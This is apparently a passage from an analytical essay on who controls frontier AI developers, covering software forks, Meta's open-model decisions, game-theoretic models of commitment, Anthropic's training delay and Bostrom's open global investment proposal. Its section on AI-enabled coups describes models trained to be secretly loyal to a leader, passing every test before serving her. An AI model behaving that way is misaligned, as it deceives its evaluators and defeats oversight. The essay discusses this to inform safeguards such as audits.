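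These devices already protect large sums. Sun, Crapis and colleagues, in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, estimate that the incentives at stake range from several million to billions of dollars, but warn that users and intermediaries can still manipulate such systems. The devices are harder to apply to AI because a large model runs in a data centre, not in a smart contract. A contract can record that the trustees voted against a release, but it cannot stop an employee with the right password from going ahead. A developer could encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among trustees, but once they combined their parts to run the model, anyone with access to the machine could copy the decrypted weights. Preventing that requires hardware that hides what it is processing even from the machine's administrator. Hu and Rong describe networks that already rent out such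 hardware.

### Terraform and Redis

If users can copy a system and leave, an owner might hesitate to mistreat them. Two disputes over software licences offer a test.

HashiCorp's Terraform lets engineers set up servers and networks by describing them in text files. HashiCorp published it for years under an open-source licence, but in August 2023 it announced that future versions would carry a licence barring others from using the code in products that compete with HashiCorp's. Versions already published kept the old licence. Several smaller companies that had built businesses on Terraform, including Spacelift, env0 and Gruntwork, asked HashiCorp to reverse the decision. When it refused, they forked the last open version. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, adopted the fork that September under the name OpenTofu. OpenTofu's first stable version came out in January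 2024.

In April 2024 HashiCorp accused OpenTofu of copying code released under Terraform's new licence, and OpenTofu denied it. The same month IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion, and Terraform still had the new licence when the sale closed in February 2025. The companies that led the fork were mainly competitors whose business HashiCorp was trying to restrict. Ordinary users could keep using Terraform for free, so most had little reason to switch.

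Redis is a database that websites use for information they need quickly. In 2018 the company behind it assured users that its core would always keep its permissive open-source licence. In March 2024 it replaced that licence with two more restrictive ones, chiefly to stop cloud providers from selling Redis as a service without paying. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Several long-standing Redis contributors who worked for other companies moved to the fork, and Amazon and Google began selling hosted versions of it.

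Redis's original author, Salvatore Sanfilippo, rejoined the company in late 2024. In May 2025 the company partly reversed its 2024 licence change by adding a recognised open-source licence as an option. This licence is stricter than the original because it requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to publish the modifications. The chief executive, Rowan Trollope, acknowledged that the 2024 change had hurt relations with the community, but said it had achieved its aim, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork.

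A simple inequality helps explain why both companies went ahead. Let R be the revenue an owner earns from users who can leave, s the share of that revenue it would lose by changing the terms, and g the extra revenue from the new terms. The change is profitable if g > sR. If R is 100 and g is 15, the owner will hold back only if it expects to lose more than 15% of R. The owner loses no revenue from the departure of users or rivals who weren't paying.

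The right to fork did not deter either owner, although it gave users a maintained open version to move to. The old licences remained in force but Redis broke its assurance about the future, as advocates of irrevocable release would predict. We can't tell from two cases how often the threat of a fork works, because an owner who gives in changes nothing and attracts little notice. Redis's later retreat suggests that the threat is stronger when large companies with their own engineers and customers are ready to act on it.

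### What a fork of a frontier model would need

OpenTofu and Valkey needed engineers and ordinary computers. A group that forked a leading AI model could afford to run its copy, but to keep up it would have to train new models, which takes far more computing power. Stanger reports that one leading laboratory has committed $250 billion to future purchases from a single cloud provider, and that the largest cloud companies will spend an estimated $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. She proposes a public alternative, a federation of libraries and other civic institutions, and estimates its full cost at $50–75 billion over five years. The upper estimate works out to $15 billion a year, about 2% of the cloud companies' annual spending. The money would pay for local systems with deliberately limited computing power, so users would have an alternative, but it would be a different kind of product.

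Volunteers might supply some of the computing power. Hu and Rong point to INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained on machines around the world, using a network that anyone could join. Another group trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, over the public internet. Muse Spark Open is more than eleven times as large as Covenant-72B, but it uses only 42 billion of its parameters at a time, so comparing total size exaggerates the difference in the computing needed for each word. Distributed training clearly works at a scale useful to many people, but it has yet to produce a rival to the leading companies' best models.

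Hiring staff is a further obstacle. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spent billions of dollars overhauling the company's AI organisation and hiring expensive researchers. A fork would have to match such salaries or persuade researchers to accept less.

A fork would also need data, which the original developer gets steadily from its hosted service. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, a listing on a site that resells access to models, offers one of Meta's models at a substantially reduced price to customers who let Meta train on their prompts and the model's replies. A fork with few users would collect little such data. It could use distillation, training its model on the output of a stronger one, but it would then depend on a leading company continuing to sell it access.

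Decentralisation has gone furthest in the software around the model. Hu and Rong divide AI systems into six layers: weights, training, computing power, the "harness" that lets a model carry out tasks as an agent, the agent's identity, and ownership. People can copy and alter a harness within hours. In an experiment called Spore.fun, agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and create offspring when the market value of their tokens passes a threshold. The offspring differ in traits such as how they write and how often they post, but these changes fall far short of training a better model. For now, a serious fork of a frontier model would probably need the backing of another very large company, so users would gain a choice of owner but a few executives would still be in charge.

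### Meta's change of policy

Meta is a direct test of whether releasing one model commits a company to releasing the next. When it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that Meta's models had to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard. In an open letter that month, he added that openness didn't undermine Meta's revenue because the company's business was not selling access to models. These were reasons why openness suited Meta, but they didn't give anyone a right to the next model.

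A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025) that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling response, and noted that Zuckerberg still promised open models in future. People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it, but they could not make Meta release Muse Spark openly.

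Meta then partly reversed course. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Zuckerberg warned against concentrating control of AI and said that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". The company released Muse Glimmer the same day. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Meta released that version about nine weeks later as Muse Spark Open.

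The terms became stricter as the models became more powerful. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, had a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use, while Muse Spark Open had the commercial limits described above. Three days before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta had launched what its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls its most capable models, and offered them through its own paid service. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company was keeping Muse Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

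Wang's reasons may be sincere, and Meta did keep its promise to publish new open models. But the company decided when to stop, when to resume and which models to hold back. It had also started selling access to its models since Zuckerberg made his case in 2024. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta hoped its return to open models would distinguish it from closed rivals and help it win support from users and governments. If so, Meta is likely to keep publishing models for as long as that strategy works.

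## The view that rules hold only when others can punish a breach

Meta twice changed its policy on open models, and nobody outside the company could do much about it. Many political scientists think any rule for powerful people is just as weak unless somebody can punish a breach.

In *Federalist 48* (1788), written to urge Americans to ratify their new constitution, James Madison asked whether it would be enough to define the powers of each branch of government precisely and "trust to these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". He thought the harder task was to give each branch some practical security against the others.

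Constitutions show this problem most clearly, because no higher authority can enforce them against a government that controls the police and the army. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, concluded that democracy is stable only if its limits are self-enforcing, meaning that officials have an interest in respecting them. That depends on citizens reacting together to a breach. An AI company does have courts above it, but much of the same problem remains because courts are slow and act only when someone with the right to sue does so.

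### A ruler facing two groups

Suppose a ruler governs two groups, A and B, each with wealth worth 8. The ruler tries to break a rule that protects them both. If the breach succeeds, each group loses 3. Resisting costs a group 1, and resistance works only if both groups resist. The table shows each group's final wealth, with A's figure first.

| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
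| A gives in | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

If A expects B to resist, A does better by resisting too, getting 7 instead of 5. If A expects B to give in, A does better by giving in, getting 5 instead of 4. The same is true of B, so joint resistance and joint surrender are both stable, even though both groups would prefer to resist together.

Let q be the chance, in A's view, that B will resist. Resisting is worthwhile for A if

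7q + 4(1 − q) > 5,

which means that q must exceed one third. More generally, a group resists if qL > c, where L is what a successful breach would cost it and c is the cost of resisting. The requirement becomes much stricter as more groups have to take part. If resistance needs all of ten groups and they decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to join before joining is worthwhile for any of them.

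A clear rule helps because each group has to guess how the other will interpret the ruler's actions. Suppose a company promises to give its trustees "appropriate influence" over releases, then releases a model after a brief phone call with one of them. An employee may be sure that this breaks the promise but think there is only a one in four chance that investors will agree. That is below the threshold, so she keeps quiet. If the company had promised never to release a model without the trustees' written and published consent, she could be almost certain that investors would see the breach too. The rule also has to be public, because a precise clause in a confidential shareholder agreement cannot help employees who have never read it.

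The earlier calculation of when a founder retakes control used a fixed value for p, the chance that somebody stops her. Here p depends on what people expect of each other. It can fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 because each group has begun to doubt that the other will act, even if the rules and everyone's interests stay the same.

A ruler can exploit this by taking from only one group. If she takes 3 from A and leaves B alone, B keeps 8 by standing aside and only 7 by helping A resist. B stands aside, and A cannot win alone. Weingast stressed that citizens find it hard to overcome such differences without something to coordinate them. B has a reason to help if it fears being next. If A is sure to resist, and stopping the ruler now would remove the danger to B, helping is worthwhile when B sees more than a one in three chance of losing 3 later. But if the ruler gives B 1 of the 3 she takes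 from A, B would lose that 1 by helping, as well as the 1 it loses by resisting, so the chance must exceed two in three. An AI founder who wants to weaken her trustees could similarly offer investors a larger return, or staff more shares, and leave the public to bear the loss.

The example leaves out free-riding, because resistance always fails unless both groups join. In a large population it can succeed without any particular person, so everyone is tempted to leave the risk to others. An early draft by de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, uses an existing model to show how large a group can keep up a shared effort on its own. Each member who contributes pays 1 and produces a benefit θ, which all the members share equally. If anyone ever fails to contribute, everyone stops for good. Let δ be the weight that people put on the next period's payoff compared with the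 present one. As long as δθ is below 1, the largest group that can keep cooperating is

n* = θ(1 − δ)/(1 − δθ).

With θ = 1.2 and δ = 0.8, the limit is six members. If a crisis makes people care less about the future, so that δ falls to 0.7, the limit drops to two.

Members can escape this limit by giving a central body the power to punish those who don't contribute, but a body with that much power can also exploit the members. In the model of de Figueiredo and Weingast, the central body takes more from members when it is hard for them to leave, and more from some than from others. By that logic, customers who depend on an AI company's hosted service are in a weaker position than those with their own copy of the weights.

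### Why a leader might want supporters who can remove him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, showed that a leader can benefit from being easy to punish, because nobody will help him win power if he can safely cheat them afterwards.

Myerson imagined an island whose ruler collects a steady income and must occasionally fight off a challenger. To fight, the ruler needs captains, whom he pays out of that income. In Myerson's numerical example, the income is 90 per period, which we can treat as a year. A challenger arrives every five years on average, each battle costs a captain 5, and people discount future income at 5% a year. If rivals bring 30 captains, the ruler's best choice is to recruit 30 too, which gives him an even chance of winning. Each captain must then expect 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the ruler pays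 out 75 and keeps 15.

Once he has won, he can do without the captains until the next challenger appears. If he keeps paying them, the present value of his position is

15/(0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100.

In the denominator, 0.05 is the discount rate, 0.2 is the yearly rate at which challengers arrive, and 0.5 is his chance of beating each one. If he stops paying, he keeps all 90 until a challenger arrives and finds him without an army. That income is worth 90/(0.05 + 0.2) = 360, so he would rather cheat, even though he is certain to lose the next battle. The captains foresee this and refuse to join him.

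Myerson's solution is to let the captains meet. Historically, rulers kept courts where their main supporters gathered regularly, and a captain's unexpected absence would warn the others. If the captains can depose the ruler as soon as he cheats one of them, cheating is worth nothing to him and honesty is worth 100, so his promise becomes credible. The captains also have little reason to invent complaints, because doing so would bring down a ruler who is paying them.

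The captains' power to remove the ruler immediately is crucial. In this example, a ruler who deals with each captain separately cannot recruit anyone once rivals have more than about 12 captains. If the captains can meet but can only refuse to fight next time, the limit is about 16. Neither ruler could compete with rivals who bring 30. Meng's *Accessing the State* uses a model of dictatorships to reach the related conclusion that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other powerful people access to the state that would let them challenge him.

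An AI founder also needs researchers and investors to join her before she can reward them. By Myerson's logic, she could recruit more of them if they could freely share information with each other and replace her. A company that forbids its staff to discuss how it keeps its commitments is more like the ruler who deals with each captain separately.

This kind of trust extends only to people who can punish a breach. Myerson emphasised that the basic agreement in his model is between a leader and his active supporters, not the general population. A founder could treat her staff and investors scrupulously while breaking a promise to the public, perhaps even at their request. Strong supporters can also make a coalition smaller. When Myerson assumed that the captains would insist on equal shares for everyone, including newcomers, the equilibrium force fell from 30 to 18 because each new member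 cost more.

### England after 1688

England after 1688 is the classic example of a government that gained trust by becoming easier to restrain. The revolution had shown that Parliament could replace a king. Government borrowing then surged, which North and Weingast took as a sign of lenders' confidence. They also linked better protection of property to lower interest rates.

Sussman and Yafeh disputed this in *Constitutions and Commitment: Evidence on the Relation between Institutions and the Cost of Capital*. They studied the risk premium on British government debt, the extra interest lenders demand because they may not be repaid. It stayed high after the revolution and rose in the following decades. During much of the eighteenth century, interest rates rose and fell with wars and political instability.

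Both findings could be correct. A government at war wants to borrow much more than usual and can often do so if it pays enough interest, so the growth in borrowing may reflect the Crown's need for money as much as lenders' trust. Some historians also doubt that the reforms were a sharp break with the past. The English case therefore supports the theory less than the borrowing figures suggest, although a government that nobody trusted could hardly have borrowed so much.

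The political scientist David Stasavage (2002) raised a different objection. As Woodruff (2010) summarises it, the effect of a veto depends on what happens if nobody agrees to anything new. Parliament could stop the Crown from repudiating its debts, but this veto did not ensure that the Crown could raise the taxes needed to repay them, and a lender needs both. Similarly, AI trustees may be able to stop a company from abolishing its safety team but have no way to make it provide the computing power the team needs.

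Woodruff also discusses Jacob Hacker's finding that American welfare policies came to protect people less because circumstances changed, even though the policies themselves stayed much the same. Similarly, a trustee veto over public releases would constrain the company less if it began to earn most of its money from models that it used only internally.

### How long constitutions last

Constitutions from many countries allow a broader test. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than 19 years. In *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimated that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 fail within 16 years. If the risk were the same every year, the 16-year estimate would mean a 4% chance of failure each year and a 35% chance over a decade.

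In an earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins and colleagues built their theory around ambitious executives, whom they saw as a principal threat to a constitution. They also found that wars and other crises make constitutions less stable, which fits the view that a crisis increases what a leader can gain from a breach. But their book reports that some design features substantially lower the risk. If so, the text matters to some extent, although countries that can agree on a well-designed constitution may have been more stable from the start.

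Whether a constitution has been replaced is only a rough measure of whether its promises were broken. A country may replace its constitution peacefully because almost everyone wants a better one, and a ruler may ignore a constitution for decades without replacing it.

Constitutions that fail early may do so partly because they leave too much at stake. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* describes a condition for stability that Weingast developed with Sonia Mittal. People who think a government threatens their property or safety will often support unconstitutional action to stop it, so a constitution is more stable if it limits how much anyone can lose. The stockholders' power to change Anthropic's trust by a large supermajority could limit what investors stand to lose. It weakens the trustees, but it also gives investors less reason to fight them by other means.

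### Presidents who try to stay

Presidential term limits are a closer comparison with a founder's promise, because they require one powerful person to give up control. They are also unusually clear, so a breach should be easy to recognise. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed attempts to evade them since 2000. The study covered 234 incumbents in 106 countries, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints* reports that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and that two thirds of those attempts succeeded, which means roughly two in nine got past the limit.

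None of the presidents who tried to stay past their term limits simply ignored the constitution. They used legal strategies, which courts mostly approved. Versteeg and colleagues, who reported this finding, suggested that people who want to enforce term limits might do better to build broad resistance movements than to rely on judges. A founder who wants her power back will probably use legal strategies too, so the trustees' right to sue may be less effective than it appears.

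We cannot tell from the figures how often presidents would succeed if all of them tried. Those who expected to fail may have left without trying, in which case the limit worked but no failed attempt was counted. Others may have been happy to retire. Presidents often influence who sits on their country's highest court, whereas AI founders normally have no say in choosing judges, so courts may restrain companies more effectively than they restrained presidents.

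The presidents' preference for legal methods is evidence that constitutional law had some effect, because otherwise they would not have needed to amend it or find a judge to reinterpret it. A likely explanation is that all their opponents would have recognised an open breach at once as the time to resist, while a court ruling in the president's favour left each opponent unsure what the others would do.

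Designers can also make a limit easier to accept. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave for a time but lets them run again later. While the president is away, rival political forces have a chance to grow stronger. A founder might similarly accept several years without a vote more readily than permanent exclusion. In the earlier calculation, the prospect of returning lowers G, the gain from retaking control, because she can get part of what she wants without breaking the rule. The arrangement helps only if the people who run the company in her absence can build enough support to resist her when she returns.

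### Does law add anything?

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, more sceptical of legal limits than most, argue that law does little to restrain a modern president, particularly during a war or a state of emergency. They think the main restraint is political, because a president needs votes, allies and public support, and would lose them by going too far. If the same is true of AI companies, the details of a trust deed matter much less than whether a founder still depends on people who would abandon her for breaking it.

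Politics restrains leaders poorly, however, when a bad leader can give the same justifications as a good one. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) observed that voters may then deny both leaders powers they would gladly give the good one. A good leader therefore has her own reasons to make a promise that a bad leader would not copy.

Suppose public trust is worth 50 to any founder. A sincere founder would lose 10 by accepting an independent board with real power over releases, because she would rarely want to do what it forbids, while an opportunist would lose 80. If accepting the board earns the public's trust, the sincere founder gains 40 overall and the opportunist loses 30, so accepting it helps people tell them apart. Both will publish a mission statement, because either would lose almost nothing by doing so.

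Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, explain how law can help even without a central authority that punishes offenders. Ordinary people can punish someone by refusing to deal with them or by damaging their reputation, but these penalties work only if enough people agree on who deserves them. A legal institution can supply a shared standard for what counts as an offence. In their model, people coordinate around that standard only if it has qualities such as clarity, stability, openness and universality. On this account, a court judgment against a founder could matter even if she ignored it, because her staff, suppliers and investors would each learn from it that the others now also thought she had broken the rules.

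Efforts to build the rule of law in poor and former communist countries had largely failed over two decades when Hadfield and Weingast wrote, and they acknowledged that they did not yet know how to create legal order where it was missing. Copying a well-drafted charter from one AI company to another may work no better if the second company's employees and investors don't expect each other to defend it.

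A sceptic could accept most of this argument, because people outside the courtroom still do the punishing. The sceptic might dispute whether a law's wording changes how many of them take part. In the two-group example it can, because a clear rule may raise q above one third. But that works only when a breach would harm each group more than resisting it would, since clear wording doesn't give people a reason to punish a breach that benefits them.

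### Who could punish an AI developer

At least six groups could punish an AI company for breaking a promise. They differ in what they could do and what might hold them back.

| Group | What it could do | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resign, refuse to carry out an order, or warn outsiders | Many own shares that a breach could make more valuable |
| Investors | Refuse new money, vote against management, or sue | They may want the trustees out of the way |
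| Customers | Take their business elsewhere | Switching is costly, and a rival may be no more trustworthy |
| Suppliers | Withhold chips or computing power | The company may be one of their largest buyers |
| Courts | Order the company to obey its charter or contracts | They need a plaintiff with the right to sue, and they take time |
| States | Fine the company, refuse it contracts, or restrict what it sells | They may want the model themselves |

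Staff can act fastest, and a company cannot easily replace experienced researchers. But they can use that power to support either side in a dispute. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed. Staff would lose some of their leverage if AI systems took over more of their work, because the founder would depend on them less, like Myerson's ruler between battles.

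A supplier can stop a company more completely than any group of customers can, but it has a financial reason not to. According to Stanger's account, one leading laboratory has committed $250 billion to a cloud provider, which would lose a great deal of revenue by cutting the laboratory off. Investors have a similar conflict of interest whenever the promise limits profits. Courts and states depend less on the company's success, so they are more plausible enforcers of promises to the public. But a government racing a foreign rival may prefer a quick release to a careful one.

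A crisis can align these interests with the founder's. Suppose the two groups are staff and investors who would each lose 3 if the founder overruled the trustees. Then the company runs short of money, and each group holds shares that would gain 2.5 in value if the company released its new model at once. Each group would now lose only 0.5 from the breach, which is less than the 1 it would lose by resisting, so neither will resist, even if it is certain that the other would join in. Only someone without such a stake, such as a regulator or a plaintiff whose shares are a small part of her wealth, would still have a reason to act.

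## The view that developers should keep some control

People who favour trusts, published weights or the threat of punishment want to stop a developer from taking back control. Many AI safety researchers also worry about the opposite failure, in which a model turns out to be dangerous and nobody can withdraw or repair it.

Suppose users discover that a certain phrasing makes a model explain how to shut down a hospital's computer network. A company that runs the model as a hosted service can block such requests within hours, suspend the accounts of people who made them, and return everyone to an older version while its staff retrain the new one. If the company had published the weights, these measures would not affect the copies people already had. Trustees who had been handed the model would first have to understand the problem and then find someone able to fix it.

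Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models closed, and Meta does the same with Muse Wonder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on "whether its developers are willing (or required) to hold it back".

Some researchers favour staged release, in which a developer starts with a small or restricted version and widens access as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI did this with its GPT-2 language model in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. In OpenAI's report on the release, Irene Solaiman and her colleagues argued that the gaps gave people time to study each version. OpenAI could not recall a version after publishing it, but it could have withheld the next one.

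In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that society "may need the option to buy time". It says competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. The signatories were defending the ability to slow down more than any company's right to decide when to do so.

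The case for retained control also depends on doubts about who would take over. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that fast-moving AI development will require quick judgement from the people in charge, much as an army relies on its field commanders. He thinks an international project would probably be slow to set up and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. The new body could also be captured, since a regulator may come to rely on the company's expertise and a government may want the model for its own purposes.

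These are good reasons not to have trustees or officials run an AI laboratory day to day, but weaker reasons to deny them a veto, because refusing permission takes much less skill than building a model.

### Four powers

Whether a developer should "keep control" is easier to answer if we separate four powers.

| Power | What its holder can do | What she needs in practice |
|---|---|---|
| To stop | Halt training, block a release or shut down a service | Control of the machines, or authority over whoever runs them |
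| To alter | Retrain the model, fix a flaw or change what it refuses to do | The weights, computing power and skilled staff |
| To direct | Decide what the model works on and for whom | Access to the model, and instructions it will follow |
| To appoint | Choose and dismiss the people who hold the other powers | Votes, or a right in the company's charter |

The power to stop a system is the easiest to separate from other forms of control. An aviation authority can ground an aeroplane it could not build, and a regulator could shut down a model it could not retrain. A developer can also share this power without losing it, because it and another body can each have the right to stop the same system. If a developer and a regulator each independently caught 60% of dangerous models, together they would catch 84%. If each also wrongly blocked 10% of safe models, again independently, together they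 would block 19%.

The power to alter a model is hard to separate from the power to direct it. Engineers who can retrain a model to fix a flaw can also retrain it to favour their employer, and an outsider cannot tell the two changes apart by looking at the weights. If a founder let trustees choose the model's goals but could still retrain it without supervision, she could undo their choice. To guard against this, the trustees would need a record of every training run and a chance to test each new version before anyone used it, which would delay urgent repairs.

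People often direct a model without being able to alter it. Customers do this every day within limits the developer sets, and trustees could do it on a larger scale by deciding which uses come first. The AI system itself could take over some of the power to direct how it is used. In November 2026, Axios reported a debate about whether people should eventually let superintelligent systems make some decisions. Amodei rejected the idea and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

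A founder who keeps the power to appoint can eventually recover the other three powers by replacing anyone who refuses her. If she gives up that power, she can still keep the power to stop the model and a supervised power to alter it. She could then withdraw a dangerous model and repair it, while other people decided what it was for and who ran the company.

### The power to stop as leverage

Someone who can switch off a system that others depend on can demand something in return for leaving it on. Let D be what a shutdown would cost the people who depend on the system, and h what it would cost the person who can order it. A concession worth t leaves the others better off than a shutdown by D − t, and the holder better off by t + h. If the two sides split the gains equally,

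t = (D − h)/2.

With D = 100 and h = 20, the holder can extract a concession worth 40. If a shutdown would hurt her as much as everyone else, she can extract nothing. The formula assumes that the others believe she would carry out the threat.

It is hard to choose who should hold the power to shut down a model. A founder whose income depends on the model will be reluctant to shut it down when it is dangerous, but for the same reason she has little leverage over its users. A regulator who loses nothing from a shutdown will be more willing to order one, and therefore has more leverage. A shutdown also does more harm as people come to rely on a system. Blocking an unreleased model inconveniences few people outside the company, but switching off a service that hospitals use every day could do great harm.

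Bostrom suggests using this leverage to protect foreign investors in an American AI company. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the company's data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could halt the data centres by withholding their messages. They could do this if the US government tried to seize the company, even if its models were safe. Requiring six countries to agree limits what any one of them can demand. Designers could also restrict shutdowns to named dangers, or add the time limits and reviews that some constitutions impose on emergency powers.

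### Anthropic's training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

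He wrote that "we" had decided on the delay. It was a voluntary choice about the company's own schedule, so the managers who made it could presumably have reversed it, and the board could have told them to. Anthropic's trustees could have objected but could not have ordered the company to wait. Amodei described the company's safety steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalise them over time, but until then the public has no promise that a court could enforce.

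The size of the delay's effect is disputed. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The two figures are compatible, because Anthropic's other research continued while the training run was delayed.

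Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expected the wait to matter more. He estimated that, if Anthropic kept it up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Outsiders also had trouble checking what the delay meant. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and now needed its computers for later stages of their training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose this. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They might be able to confirm that no run had started, but they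 would find it harder to establish that one would otherwise have started in November.

Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Delaying its next product so soon after listing carries some risk with new shareholders. But if Lifland is right about the effect, a less sincere company could have made the same gesture, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if restraint required a much larger sacrifice.

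Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it concluded it could not do so safely. But the people who would make that judgment have a lot to lose if Anthropic stops. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

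Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary restraint. He proposes that the government should be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland foresees "many huge problems" with such a power but prefers it to trusting companies to judge their own activities. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but they agree that developers should not be the only ones able to stop a model.

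### How a few people could seize power

A developer that can restrain a powerful system can also use it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

They described three ways this could happen. First, leaders who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that obey only the leader could replace them, so the ruler would no longer need what Myerson calls captains. Second, the head of an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to her, so that they passed every test and then served her interests once governments or armies depended on them. Third, a few insiders might have sole access to systems far better than any human at hacking, weapons design or political strategy,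 and use them to gain power until nobody could resist.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to adopt and enforce rules against such misuse, including misuse by their own leaders. They also want audits that look for secret loyalties. They want developers to share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has an exclusive advantage. They add that governments should oversee AI companies more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

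No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument depends on a forecast of what future systems will be able to do. But history supports part of it, since leaders have often lost power when their own forces refused to obey. The argument is mainly against letting a few people alter and direct a model without supervision. The power to stop a model is less useful to someone planning a coup, except as leverage.

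The argument does not favour handing everything to the state either, since presidents and generals could also use obedient AI systems. Publishing the weights would end the insiders' exclusive access, but nobody could then withdraw the model. Sharing access among several companies and public bodies would avoid that problem, but would make secrecy somewhat harder to maintain. The security protections Anthropic wanted time to improve make a model harder to steal, but if they also give fewer employees access, fewer people will be able to notice misuse by the company's leaders.

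### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes a compromise in which a company stays in charge of developing advanced AI but people and governments worldwide can own shares. In his most detailed example, a single American company lists on the stock market and foreign governments may buy large stakes, perhaps up to 20% each. The US government can block unsafe products or halt development of more advanced models, but it promises not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes. Bostrom calls this a "kind of dual veto" because neither the company nor the government could act alone. He also describes a version with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation.

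The proposal divides the four powers. Managers keep the power to alter the model and most of the power to direct it, the government shares the power to stop it, and shareholders appoint the board. Bostrom hopes that influential people in many countries would defend the arrangement because they owned part of the company. He also prefers established property law to an untested institution built for AI.

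A company could be widely owned but still controlled by a few people. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and special shares, some of which could go to founders, carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares as special shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. The numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the company would have to choose a share structure that achieved this.

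Bostrom acknowledges that people without savings would have almost no say. He replies that the realistic alternative might be a project owned by the US government, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, against perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. But founders and early investors hold unusually large stakes in AI companies, so ownership of one such company could be much more unequal than share ownership worldwide. Some critics also object to rewarding those people for building a technology that the critics consider reckless.

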